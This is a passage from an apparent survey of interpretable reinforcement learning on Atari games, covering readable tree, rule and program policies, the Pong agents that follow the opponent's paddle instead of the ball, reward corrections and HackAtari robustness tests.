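If a decision tree has the vertical distance from the paddle to the ball as a concept, it needs one comparison to determine whether the paddle is below the ball. Without that concept, on a court 160 pixels high, a tree could divide the ball's possible heights into 16 bands of 10 pixels, which takes 15 comparisons, and then compare the paddle's height with the middle of each band, which takes another 16. This tree has 31 comparisons in total and can still be wrong when the two heights are within 5 pixels of each other.

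Kohler and colleagues built this subtraction into the tree. Their system, INTERPRETER, copies a trained network much as VIPER does, but each comparison in its tree can use either one value or the difference between any two. It then turns the tree into a short Python program that a person can edit. On eight Atari games with OCAtari's object states, trees without differences never came close to matching the network's performance, however large they were.

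With differences, trees of 16 nodes (seven comparisons and eight endpoints) outperformed the original network in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. At 64 nodes, they matched or beat it in six of the eight games. Tennis was one of the two exceptions. INTERPRETER produces a tree in a few minutes on an ordinary processor, but the network has to be trained first.

The number of possible differences grows quickly with the number of input values, as the number of relations does in SCoBots. Seaquest has 172 input values, which give 14,706 differences. INTERPRETER first removes values that never change, leaving 54 values and 1,431 differences. Without this step, the computer ran out of memory in some games. Nobody has to choose the relations by hand, but the algorithm can choose differences that mean nothing to a reader.

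### When a tree is too large to read

How readable a decision tree is depends on what the reader wants to know. Bastani and colleagues' trees for Pong had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly from object positions. A balanced tree of that size has about 500 endpoints, but each decision takes only about nine comparisons, which a person could follow in a minute. Checking that the tree never does anything foolish would mean looking at every endpoint, and Kohler and colleagues consider trees like this too large to be interpretable.

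Software can check a decision tree even when people can't read it. Bastani and colleagues created a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent and used a program to try to prove that their tree would never miss the ball. The program found a starting position from which the tree lost. After they lengthened the paddle slightly, the proof succeeded. They couldn't do the same for the Atari game because they had no equations for its physics. For that game, they verified only a more limited property, that small changes in the input don't change the action.

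### Logic rules and polynomials

NUDGE, a system from 2023, expresses a policy as logic rules over a given object state. It uses a trained neural network to guide its search for useful rules. Emunds and colleagues print its 16 rules for Seaquest, which contain 46 conditions in total. One rule can be read as "Fire left if the submarine is facing left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth."

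Each rule is easier to understand than a path through the Pong tree, because its conditions have names. The policy is harder to understand when several rules apply at once. NUDGE has one rule for going up to evade an enemy and another for going down, with identical conditions. The choice between them depends on their learned weights, so a person who reads only the rules can't predict which way the submarine will go. People also have to write the functions that define terms such as "close by".

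INSIGHT, the system in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, learns objects' coordinates from pixels and uses them in a polynomial to calculate a score for each action. Its policy for Pong consists of five formulas with about 80 terms in total. A typical term is 0.59 times the paddle's vertical coordinate in one frame times its vertical coordinate in another. One of the formulas for moving up doesn't include the ball, although the ball still affects the choice of action through the formulas for other actions.

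A person could calculate INSIGHT's next move by hand from its formulas without understanding why the move was good, so a language model writes an explanation of the formulas. Kohler and colleagues suspected in 2024 that such explanations come mostly from the language model's prior knowledge of the game, though current models are much better at algebra. A simple test would be to reverse some of the signs in the formulas, hide the name of the game, and check whether the explanation changes accordingly.

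### GRAIL's learned relations

Even a well-named condition can mean different things in different games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder, whereas in Seaquest a diver can be to the left at any depth. BlendRL, which mixes readable rules with a neural policy, relies on people to write a separate definition for each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) extends BlendRL so that the agent learns these definitions.

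In GRAIL, each relation is a small neural network that receives the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. If the network learned from rewards alone, it could swap "left" and "right" without any loss of score. A language model therefore writes a generic definition of each relation, and training penalises disagreement with it:

loss = BlendRL's loss + c × (1 − kt/T) × disagreement

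Here c sets the strength of the penalty, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. If k is 1, the penalty fades to zero by the end of training. The agent measures the disagreement at 2,401 points on a grid of possible distances. If the generic definition gives a point a truth value of 0.9 and the learned one gives it 0.2, that point contributes 1.47. If both give it 0.9, it contributes 0.33.

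The researchers first trained only the rules and relations, in versions of the games without enemies. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet each supplied a set of definitions, so some table entries have two scores.

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 | Not reported |
| Language model, unchanged | 1,112 and 910 | 783 and 559 | −5,171 and −5,388 |
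| Learned from rewards alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL | 3,540 and 3,625 | 874 and 981 | −5,253 and −5,021 |
| None (pixel agent) | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |

GRAIL's definitions worked about as well as the experts' in Kangaroo and Seaquest, although the experts' scores come from the earlier BlendRL work and the conditions may have differed. The language model's guidance made a large difference only in Kangaroo. In the other two games, learning from rewards alone gave similar scores, but we can't determine from scores whether the learned definition of a concept such as "left" still matched its ordinary meaning.

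The researchers then fixed the definitions, brought back the enemies and trained a neural policy alongside the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's definitions scored 8,155 but reached the child only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with human definitions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest score, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, which GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions did about once per game.

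A GRAIL rule reads like a NUDGE rule, but its words are now defined by neural networks with about 2,300 weights each. Since each network has only two inputs, a person can draw its output as a map and see everything it has learned. Some of these maps don't match the names, so someone who read only the rule would be misled. In several training runs, "left of the ladder" was also true for a ladder on another floor, and "on the ladder" gave higher values near the top of the screen even for ladders lower down. The agents' play also tended to improve as their definitions moved away from the language model's, so training on rewards can encourage drift that makes a rule harder to trust.

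GRAIL takes its object states from OCAtari, and its neural policy also receives pixels. A language model wrote the rules themselves.

### NEXUS's choice of skills

Emunds and colleagues gave up on explaining individual joystick moves. Their system, NEXUS, has a separate neural network for each skill, such as fighting enemies or rescuing divers, and a short readable program that chooses the skill at every step. In Seaquest, the program works like this:

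1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The researchers used GPT-4o to draft the skills, their rewards and the program from the game's manual, then adjusted distances, priorities and rewards by hand. All the skills learn together, each from its own reward, even from steps when another skill is in control. In a second version, several conditions can be true at once, and a learned network chooses among the permitted skills. This handles conflicts more flexibly, but the final choice is no longer fully readable.

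The agents received object states from versions of the games rewritten in JAX. The table shows averages over six training runs for the NEXUS agents and the ordinary network.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Progress to the top floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (PQN) | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural choice of skill | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
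| NEXUS, readable choice | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

PQN is a newer variant of DQN that plays many copies of a game in parallel. Progress above 100% presumably means that an agent continued into the next level.

The readable program did not reduce performance in Seaquest. In Kangaroo, it had a lower average score than the neural agent but climbed further, and the neural agent's scores varied so much between runs that the difference in score means little. BlendRL did at least as well on most measures, but people had to write much more of its policy. Emunds and colleagues also tested NEXUS with 10% of objects missed and position errors of about 3 pixels. Seaquest results fell only slightly when the agents had also trained with these errors.

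However, a reader learns little from the explanations for most decisions. In the version with a learned choice, the Seaquest agent spent 20% of its steps collecting divers and 7% surfacing, so the explanation for the remaining 73% was "fight". The reason the agent turned left or fired at a given moment is in an unreadable network.

| System | What a person can read | Starting point | What remains hard to read |
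|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots | Tree of comparisons between concepts | Object states; pixels in Grandien and colleagues' version | The tree as a whole |
| INTERPRETER | Short Python program | Object states | Differences with no natural meaning |
| NUDGE | Named rules for each action | Object states | The choice between conflicting rules |
| INSIGHT | Polynomials and a written explanation | Pixels | The purpose of the terms |
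| GRAIL | Named rules and a map of each relation | Object states, plus pixels for the neural policy | Moves by the neural policy |
| NEXUS | The current skill and why it was chosen | Object states | Every joystick move |

### Can people read these policies?

Few studies have tested how well people understand these policies, and researchers mostly rely on substitute measures. Kohler and colleagues used running time as one such measure, reasoning that simpler policies take less computation. Their Python programs took 79 microseconds per decision, compared with 466 for the neural networks. But the equivalent trees took 236 microseconds in a standard software library, three times as long as the programs. The trees' logic was no harder to understand, so running time is a poor measure of readability.

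Emunds and colleagues counted the conditions a reader must check to follow a decision. In Seaquest, NUDGE requires 23.6 checks on average, compared with 3 for the NEXUS program, and they cite the old finding that people can hold about seven items in mind. Their calculation assumes that a reader goes through NUDGE's rules from top to bottom and that every rule is equally likely to apply. It also leaves out everything inside the NEXUS skills, while NUDGE's rules specify the joystick actions themselves.

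The same average for the printed Pong tree is 6.3 comparisons, within the limit of seven. Yet Emunds and colleagues present that tree as an example of a policy too large to interpret easily. A short average path makes individual decisions easy to follow, but the whole policy can still be hard to understand.

They leave a study of human readers for future work. It could show readers a policy and a frame and ask them to predict the next move, or insert a mistake into the policy and measure how often readers find it. A second group given only heat maps would provide a comparison.

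Delfosse and colleagues found a Pong shortcut in a SCoBot's tree, which is the best evidence so far that someone can learn something new from such a policy. They had designed the agent, so we don't know whether an outsider with the same tree would have noticed it.

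## Finding and correcting wrong reasons

Delfosse and colleagues found a shortcut in the decision tree of a SCoBot that played Pong. The agent was lining up with the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This shortcut was not visible in the score, as the agent was winning its games by about 17 points.

### Why the opponent's paddle can stand in for the ball

The built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so its height and the ball's had a correlation of 99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play.

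An agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle accurately enough to play well. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a range of 156 pixels, its standard deviation is 45 pixels, and the estimate has a typical error of √(1 − 0.996²) × 45 ≈ 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels high, so it can still hit the ball when its centre is up to 8 pixels away.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen. That may be true of pixel agents, but the SCoBots received positions derived from the console's memory, where the ball doesn't flicker. A simpler explanation is that the paddle's and ball's positions are nearly interchangeable, so using either earns nearly the same reward and training does little to favour the ball.

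To test the shortcut by breaking the correlation, the researchers first made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it play as usual. SCoBots and pixel agents both fell to the level of random play, although the ball still moved exactly as before.

In a second variant, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Scores dropped in this version too, according to Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*. If the opponent hits the ball at height 60 and the ball arrives at height 140, an agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle waits 80 pixels away from the ball. This is the cleaner test. An invisible paddle gives the agent an input unlike any in its training, which could cause trouble for other reasons, but a paddle that stands still looks normal. (Blüml and colleagues later ran tests of this kind in many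 more games, using a suite called HackAtari.)

Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had already suspected the shortcut in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley wrote their own version of Pong and trained pixel agents against an opponent that always followed the ball. After about 6,000 rounds of training, the agents often reached 21 points, but they did no better than random play against a person, or against an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random.

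Agents that trained against this less predictable opponent never scored more than 15 points. Neuwirth and Riley then widened the ball from 2 pixels to 6. The resulting agent outperformed all the others and could compete with a person. This suggests that agents had relied on the opponent's paddle partly because the ball was hard to see.

These results came from behaviour alone, so they left other explanations open. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes Pong agents that perfect a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent can't return. An agent that depends on such a routine could also fail when the opponent changes. The SCoBot's tree showed a specific comparison that the researchers could test.

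### What the heat maps showed

Heat maps of the pixel agents had not revealed the problem, because they were bright on the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if an agent followed the ball and aimed it past the opponent.

Heat maps highlight parts of the image but don't show how the network uses them, as Rudin objected. For example, one Pong agent might move its paddle to the ball's height and use the opponent's position to aim, while another might move to the opponent's height and use the ball to time its shot. Both agents use the positions of the ball and the two paddles, so their heat maps can look the same, but only the first can still return the ball when the opponent is invisible.

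Other researchers had made heat maps of Pong agents with different methods. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, used a method called Grad-CAM:

map = ELU( Σ α_k L_k )

Here L_k shows where the network's k-th image filter responds, and α_k is the average effect of that response on the score of the chosen action. The function ELU leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones.

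Weitkamp and colleagues compared an agent trained for 500,000 frames, which averaged 15 points, with one trained for at least 40 million, which averaged a perfect 21. In several frames, the first agent's map was bright on the ball while the agent moved up to match it, and they concluded that the agent was tracking the ball. But the opponent's paddle is usually at nearly the same height as the ball, so the movement doesn't show whether the agent was following the ball or the paddle. The second agent had learned a single winning shot and repeated it in almost every round.

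In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a strong agent's heat map highlighted little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, not even the ball. The paper attributes this to the game's predictability. Depending on the agent and the method, heat maps have highlighted all three objects, mainly the ball, or mainly the agent's paddle, but nobody inferred the shortcut from any of them.

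A map can also stay nearly the same when an agent's behaviour changes. In Amidar, a maze game, Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. When they replaced the displayed score with random numbers or kept resetting it to zero, the agent played worse, but the map hardly changed. Enemies also seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, but measurements showed almost no relationship between brightness and distance.

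Working with objects instead of pixels doesn't remove this kind of confusion. Dillies and colleagues built COMET (unrelated to the planning system of the same name), a tool that reads the console's memory and writes equations for how each object moves. In Pong, it correctly identified the bytes for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. But it also wrote an equation in which the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, because this is nearly always true and is simpler than the real rule. The researchers propose having the tool change the ball's speed and check whether the paddle equation still holds, but they had not yet added this step.

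### Removing the opponent from the concepts

To correct the Pong agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. It averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agent with the full list, which shows that the new agent doesn't need the opponent's position to play well. It could also play against the invisible opponent, but this result is less informative because hiding an object can't affect an agent that never receives it.

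The researchers also found a correction that keeps the opponent in the list. They gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, mainly to help it score its first points sooner. To beat the opponent, a player usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of the paddle, and about 78% of such shots succeed. For a paddle in a random position, the chance of a winning shot is therefore:

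6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 3%

At that rate, an untrained agent needs about 33 attempts to score a point. In the experiment, this took 2,230 steps on average, and about 820 with the extra reward. Agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent's paddle, presumably because the reward made the ball's actual position more important.

### Changing the reward in Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, the fault was in the game's own reward. The player can earn more points by punching monkeys than by climbing to her child, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor. The reward that Delfosse and colleagues added for following the route depends on the floor number:

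- On odd floors: reward = dx − dy/5
- On even floors: reward = −dx − dy/5

Here dx is how far the player has moved right since the last step, and dy is how far she has moved down. On the bottom floor, numbered 3, moving 4 pixels right earns a reward of 4, and climbing 5 pixels earns 1. An agent loses as much by moving back as it earned by moving forward, so it can't collect this reward by walking back and forth on one floor.

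In Skiing, the difficulty was the delay. The skier loses 3 to 7 points at every step for the time taken, but the game doesn't reward the gates until the end of the run. An agent therefore has trouble connecting the final reward with a gate it passed long before. The researchers added a reward for approaching the two flags of the next gate. Written so that getting closer counts as positive, it is:

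R₁ = Σ over both flags of (previous distance − current distance)

The agent learned to stop between the flags. With straight-line distances in the formula, the sum of the two distances is smallest there, so skiing on would reduce the reward. The researchers then added a second reward, R₂, equal to the skier's downhill speed. With both rewards, the average score rose from −23,004 to −6,530.

The table shows human-normalised scores before and after the corrections.

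| Game | Main correction | Pixel agent | SCoBot before | SCoBot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent removed from the objects | 105% | 107% | 108% |
| Kangaroo | Reward for progress towards the child | 25% | 91% | 134% |
| Skiing | Rewards for approaching the flags and for speed | −46% | −46% | 83% |

Delfosse and colleagues write that the corrected Skiing agents reach human scores, but the agents' average is somewhat below the human score, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The researchers also removed some concepts in Kangaroo and Skiing, so the new rewards may not account for the whole improvement.

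The correction changed the agent's reasons most in Pong but hardly affected its score there, so testing only on ordinary games would not have revealed the problem.

### How much the expert contributed

An expert who removes concepts and adds rewards supplies part of the solution. In Kangaroo, the expert supplied a large part, because the reward includes the height of the floors and the direction to walk on each one. In Skiing, the expert rewarded the agent for heading for the gates and going fast, which is most of what a human beginner would need to know. The help in Pong was much smaller, since the expert only removed concepts.

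Without the expert's guidance, SCoBots already scored competitively with the pixel agents, but they had the faults that the expert later corrected. They depended on the opponent's paddle in Pong, completed the Kangaroo level far less often than the guided agents and did worse than random play in Skiing. Readable concepts made bad policies easier to find and correct but didn't prevent the agents from learning them.

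Delfosse and colleagues don't report testing the extra rewards on an agent that sees only pixels, though a program can calculate these rewards from object positions during training and give them to any agent. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement in Kangaroo and Skiing depended on the concept bottleneck and how much came from a better reward.

A researcher could also correct a pixel agent in Pong by painting over the opponent's paddle during training, but she would first have to know that the paddle was the problem, which the readable tree helped to show. In Kangaroo and Skiing, a person could have noticed that something was wrong by watching the agent or checking its score.

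Experts can also make an agent worse. The guided agent scored lower in Boxing, where it was missing concepts that had looked unnecessary to the experts who removed them.

GRAIL, from Shindo and colleagues, and NEXUS use language models to do some of the expert's work in building a policy, but neither searches a finished policy for shortcuts.

### Correcting concepts during play

A person can also correct the concept values while an agent is playing. Ye and colleagues tested this with their LICORICE agents. They made the concept estimates worse, then measured how much the reward recovered as they restored the true values.

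In CartPole, the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every concept. In three environments with discrete concepts, they randomly changed each value with a probability of 0.2.

These errors are severe. With 12 concepts, as in DoorKey, 2.4 values would be wrong on average in each frame, and all 12 would be right in only 0.8¹² ≈ 7% of frames. In CartPole, the pole's angle has to stay between −0.21 and 0.21, so noise of 0.2 makes it hard to tell even which way the pole is leaning. The same noise matters much less for the cart's position, which can range from −2.4 to 2.4.

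The researchers restored the concepts as follows:

1. They restored each concept on its own and measured how much the reward improved.
2. They ranked the concepts by this improvement.
3. They restored the concepts one after another in that order, without undoing the earlier corrections.

The noise greatly reduced the reward, and the reward rose as they restored more concepts. This confirms that the action selector uses the concept values and responds sensibly when someone corrects them. (Raman and colleagues also improved play in CartPole by correcting concepts, in their case the predictor's own errors.)

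The ranking puts the most useful corrections first, so a person who didn't know the ranking would probably see slower improvement. The simulator also supplied the true values at every step. A person couldn't type in the position of a Pong ball 15 times a second, but could correct a value that rarely changes, such as whether a door is open.

Ye and colleagues show two such cases in DoorKey, where changing only the value for "door open" changes the agent's action. For example, if the concept predictor marks a closed door as open, the agent may try to walk through it instead of opening it. Correcting that one value lets the same action selector choose the right move.

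### Misread concepts and bad rules

In the notation policy(s) = f(g(s)), g predicts the concepts and f selects the action. The DoorKey agent's fault was in g, which passed a wrong value to a suitable rule. The Pong agent's fault was in f, which applied an unsuitable rule to correct values.

In the earlier frame, the ball is at height 80, the agent's paddle at 110 and the opponent's at 82. A person checking these values finds nothing to fix, and the agent is right to move up. But if it moves up because of the opponent's paddle, it will make a mistake when the opponent stops following the ball, even though the concept values will still be correct.

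Concept intervention can reveal this kind of fault but not repair it. A tester could change the ball's height to 140 and leave the opponent's paddle at 82. An agent that follows the ball should now move down, while one that follows the opponent will still move up. The tester would also need to change the ball's previous position, because otherwise the ball would seem to have jumped 60 pixels in one frame. This test works even if the action selector is an unreadable neural network, but someone must first suspect that the agent is following the opponent's paddle.

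The designer has to change the action selector to repair a bad rule. Delfosse and colleagues did this by removing a concept or adding a reward and then retraining. Kohler and colleagues' INTERPRETER allows a more direct repair because a person can edit its programs by hand. In Pong, the person could replace the opponent's height with the ball's height in the faulty comparison. The other comparisons would still come from a network that had learned the shortcut, so the edited program would need testing against an opponent that behaves differently.

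A concept predictor can also learn a shortcut. Ye and colleagues leave the opponent out of their Pong concepts, but their concept predictor still receives the whole screen as input and could learn to estimate the ball's height partly from the position of the opponent's paddle. The value labelled "ball" would then be roughly right in ordinary games and wrong when the opponent stopped moving.

Correcting that value by hand would fix one move, but the predictor would repeat the mistake in the next frame. Ye and colleagues don't report testing their agents with a hidden or motionless opponent. If such a test revealed a shortcut, the predictor would need more labelled frames in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights.

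## Object-state agents in altered games

The Pong shortcut only showed up in the scores once researchers changed how the opponent behaved. HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations of over 30 Atari games, allows the same kind of test in other games. Blüml and colleagues built it and used it to test whether agents had learned the games or only rules that happen to work in the original versions.

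The source code of the games isn't public, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while a game is running. To make the Pong opponent stand still, for example, it checks the byte for the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. Other variations stop the cars in Freeway, remove the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, line up the ice floes in Frostbite or load a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The edits take almost no time, so the altered games run about as fast as the originals.

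### Why easier games are a sharper test

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road. If a researcher doubles the speed of the cars and an agent's score halves, the drop is weak evidence of what the agent has learned, because a person who understands the game perfectly might also do worse. If the researcher stops the cars instead, anyone who knows that the chicken has to cross the road should score more. An agent whose score falls must depend on some feature of the traffic that is irrelevant to crossing.

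An agent's score can drop in an easier version of a game for several reasons, which can't be told apart from scores alone. In Pong, agents used the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball. In Kangaroo, where agents tend to punch monkeys for points, a PPO pixel agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the monkeys were removed. That agent had found a good way to earn the reward it was given, so the fault lies more in the reward than in a misleading correlation. A network can also fail because the altered screen is unlike anything it saw in training.

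### Agents and people on the same changes

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The pixel agents included DQN, three newer methods based on it, PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The other agents received information about objects and chose actions with neural networks or, in the case of the SCoBots, decision trees. Most agents had trained for 200 million frames of the original games, about 39 days of continuous play, and none could train on the variations.

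The researchers measured how much each agent's lead over random play changed:

change = [(altered score − altered random score) − (original score − original random score)] / |original score − original random score|

In Freeway, random play scores 0 normally and about 0.5 when the cars are stopped. The PPO pixel agent's score fell from 31 in the normal game to 7.6 with the cars stopped. Subtracting the random scores gives 31 and 7.1, so its change was (7.1 − 31) / 31 = −77%.

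To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited people online and kept the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation, in that order, for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man.

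On the same 15 variations, IMPALA lost more than half of its lead over random play in 10 games, and the other pixel agents did worse. SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine games. Across the full set of variations, they lost 20%, the least of any agent.

The comparison with people isn't entirely even. People, unlike the agents, could keep learning while they played the variation. The study's example instructions also told Freeway players that all the cars would be stopped. Every participant played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice.

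Recolouring the ball and paddle in Breakout, moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, and removing the mountains in Star Gunner shouldn't make those games much easier. People's scores still rose by 21% to 23% in these games, which gives a rough idea of how much the practice helped. Their scores doubled in Freeway and rose fivefold in Kangaroo, so practice probably explains only a small part of those gains. The averages are imprecise, though, because only eight or nine people played each game.

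The study also measures adaptation rather than skill. Against the motionless Pong opponent, IMPALA's average score fell from 9 to 6. People improved from −15 to −12 but still lost badly.

### Changed colours and changed rules

Object states helped most when only a game's appearance changed. The table shows scores in the original and the altered game. Its object-state agent uses a neural network and absolute positions.

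| Change | People | PPO pixel agent | Object-state agent | SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: agent's boxer is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway: cars are stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite: floes are aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
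| Bank Heist: two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

The agents in the first two rows were stable because they received positions from the console's memory, and painting a boxer red doesn't change the byte that stores his position. An agent that had to find the boxer on the screen might fail to detect him. OCAtari's colour filter, for example, would need a new rule for the red boxer. These results show that an action selector doesn't need colour, but not that a complete agent working from pixels would cope with the change.

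When the rules or the layout changed, the neural object-state agent did about as badly as the pixel agent. In Freeway with stopped cars, it had the exact position of every car but never got the chicken across. It may have learned to wait for moving cars to open a gap, in which case it could wait forever when they were stopped. The SCoBot scored 41 in Freeway, more than the average person, but failed in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man.

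In Kangaroo without enemies, every object-based agent scored 0, including the SCoBots. Delfosse and colleagues' guided SCoBots had learned the route to the child, which should be easier to follow when nothing attacks the player. Either the SCoBots that Blüml and colleagues tested had trained without the extra reward for following the route, or their trees depended on the enemies. Inspecting the trees could reveal such a dependence, but Blüml and colleagues report only the scores.

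The SCoBots' overall loss of 20% is hard to interpret without their original scores, because an agent that has learned little can still keep its whole score. In Breakout they kept all of their 21 points, but the pixel agent had scored 391 in the original game. IMPALA lost a larger share of its score than the SCoBots but still averaged above the expert human reference on the altered games.

### Masking the background

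Another approach gives the agent a simplified picture instead of a list of positions. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, introduced OCCAM, which blacks out everything outside the objects' bounding boxes and gives the result to an ordinary PPO network. They tested four kinds of mask:

- **Object masks** keep each object's appearance.
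- **Binary masks** fill every box with white.
- **Class masks** give each type of object its own shade.
- **Planes** put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

All the agents scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. When the opponent stood still, the average score fell to −4 for the pixel agent and −21 for an agent with a list of object properties. The agents with masks still won by 8 to 20 points on average, although the results for binary masks and planes varied widely. When the opponent was hidden, all the agents with masks scored 21 and the agent with the list scored −21.

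The researchers conclude that agents don't need symbolic positions to avoid the Pong shortcut, which seems right for that game. The masks still show the opponent's paddle, so the agents could have used the shortcut, but they mostly didn't depend on it. The agent given the list of positions had more exact information about the ball and still relied on the opponent.

It is less clear why the masks worked. Blüml and colleagues suggest that image filters favour things that are close together, and the ball touches the agent's paddle while the opponent's paddle is on the far side. But the ordinary pixel agent has the same kind of filters and still learned the shortcut. Another possible explanation is that the masks make the ball stand out as a bright patch on black. This would fit Neuwirth and Riley's finding that a wider ball produced better Pong agents. A researcher could test this by keeping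 the background and brightening only the ball.

Masks protect an agent less well in other games. In the HackAtari study, agents with object masks or binary masks scored 0 when the cars in Freeway were stopped. Removing the background can also remove something the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and must avoid the banks, which the masks hide. Agents with masks still scored about 8,000 in the original game, as much as the pixel agent. In a variation called Linear River, the pixel agent scored 6,689 and the agents with masks only 2,705 to 2,932. The agents with masks had probably memorized the river's usual course and couldn't see that it had changed.

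OCCAM also can't replace a concept bottleneck, because a person can see which objects the agent receives but can't read or correct the positions and distances the network computes internally. The masks need an object finder as well. The boxes in these experiments appear to have come from the simulator, since the released code is a set of wrappers for OCAtari.

### Relative positions in altered games

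Derstroff and colleagues tested their agents on ten HackAtari variations after training on the original games. They report these losses:

| Agent | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple network, absolute positions | 62% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 30% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 7% |
| Transformer, relative positions (ORBiT) | 4% |
| Pixel agent | 7% |

Measuring positions relative to the player's object therefore removed most of the loss for both networks. This is guaranteed when the whole screen shifts, but not in these variations, because they change the scene itself.

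This table shows which games account for the difference. It gives the share of their original score that agents kept, calculated from average scores and measured from the lowest possible score (−100 in Boxing, −21 in Pong and 0 elsewhere).

| Change | Simple network, absolute | Simple network, relative | ORBiT | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien: one egg left | 8% | 105% | 105% | 116% |
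| Amidar: all enemies are pigs | 51% | 99% | 97% | 102% |
| Boxing: boxers swap places | 100% | 99% | 101% | 99% |
| Breakout: ball is pulled down | 118% | 110% | 84% | 90% |
| Freeway: cars are stopped | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frostbite: floes are rearranged | 6% | 58% | 82% | 16% |
| Kangaroo: random starting floor | 99% | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 5% | 7% | 9% | 12% |
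| Pong: opponent hidden | 5% | 100% | 103% | 100% |
| Space Invaders: left shield removed | 105% | 69% | 103% | 85% |

The advantage of relative positions comes mainly from Alien, Amidar, Freeway, Frostbite and Pong. In Pong, the agents with relative positions no longer needed the opponent, possibly because they receive the height difference between ball and paddle as a single number, which makes following the ball easier to learn. The researchers didn't test the motionless opponent, which would have been a cleaner check.

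Relative positions did not help agents in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The object list omits walls, so an agent has to learn the maze's layout by trial and error, and what it learned about the old maze is wrong in the new one. The pixel agent's performance fell almost as much, even though its input includes the walls.

### Why the pixel agents' results differ

Pixel agents did badly on most variations in the HackAtari study, but in Derstroff and colleagues' study they lost only 7% of their performance, as little as the simple network with relative positions. Most of this disagreement comes from which variations the researchers chose and how they averaged the results.

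Derstroff and colleagues' ten variations don't include recolouring, which is among the most harmful changes for pixel agents. The hidden-opponent variation of Pong only deletes the opponent from OCAtari's object list. The opponent's paddle stays on the screen, so the pixel agent was playing the ordinary game.

The details of a variation also affect an agent's score. The HackAtari study placed the stopped cars in Freeway in two arrangements, and the same PPO pixel agent scored 39 in one and 7.6 in the other. Derstroff and colleagues used a third arrangement, in which their pixel agent kept its full score.

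Only four variations appear in both studies:

| Change | PPO pixel agent, HackAtari study | PPO pixel agent, ORBiT study |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar: all enemies are pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 578 → 591 |
| Frostbite: floes are rearranged | 301 → 9 | 285 → 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 326 | 3,907 → 466 |
| Boxing: boxers swap places | 99 → 57 | 92 → 91 |

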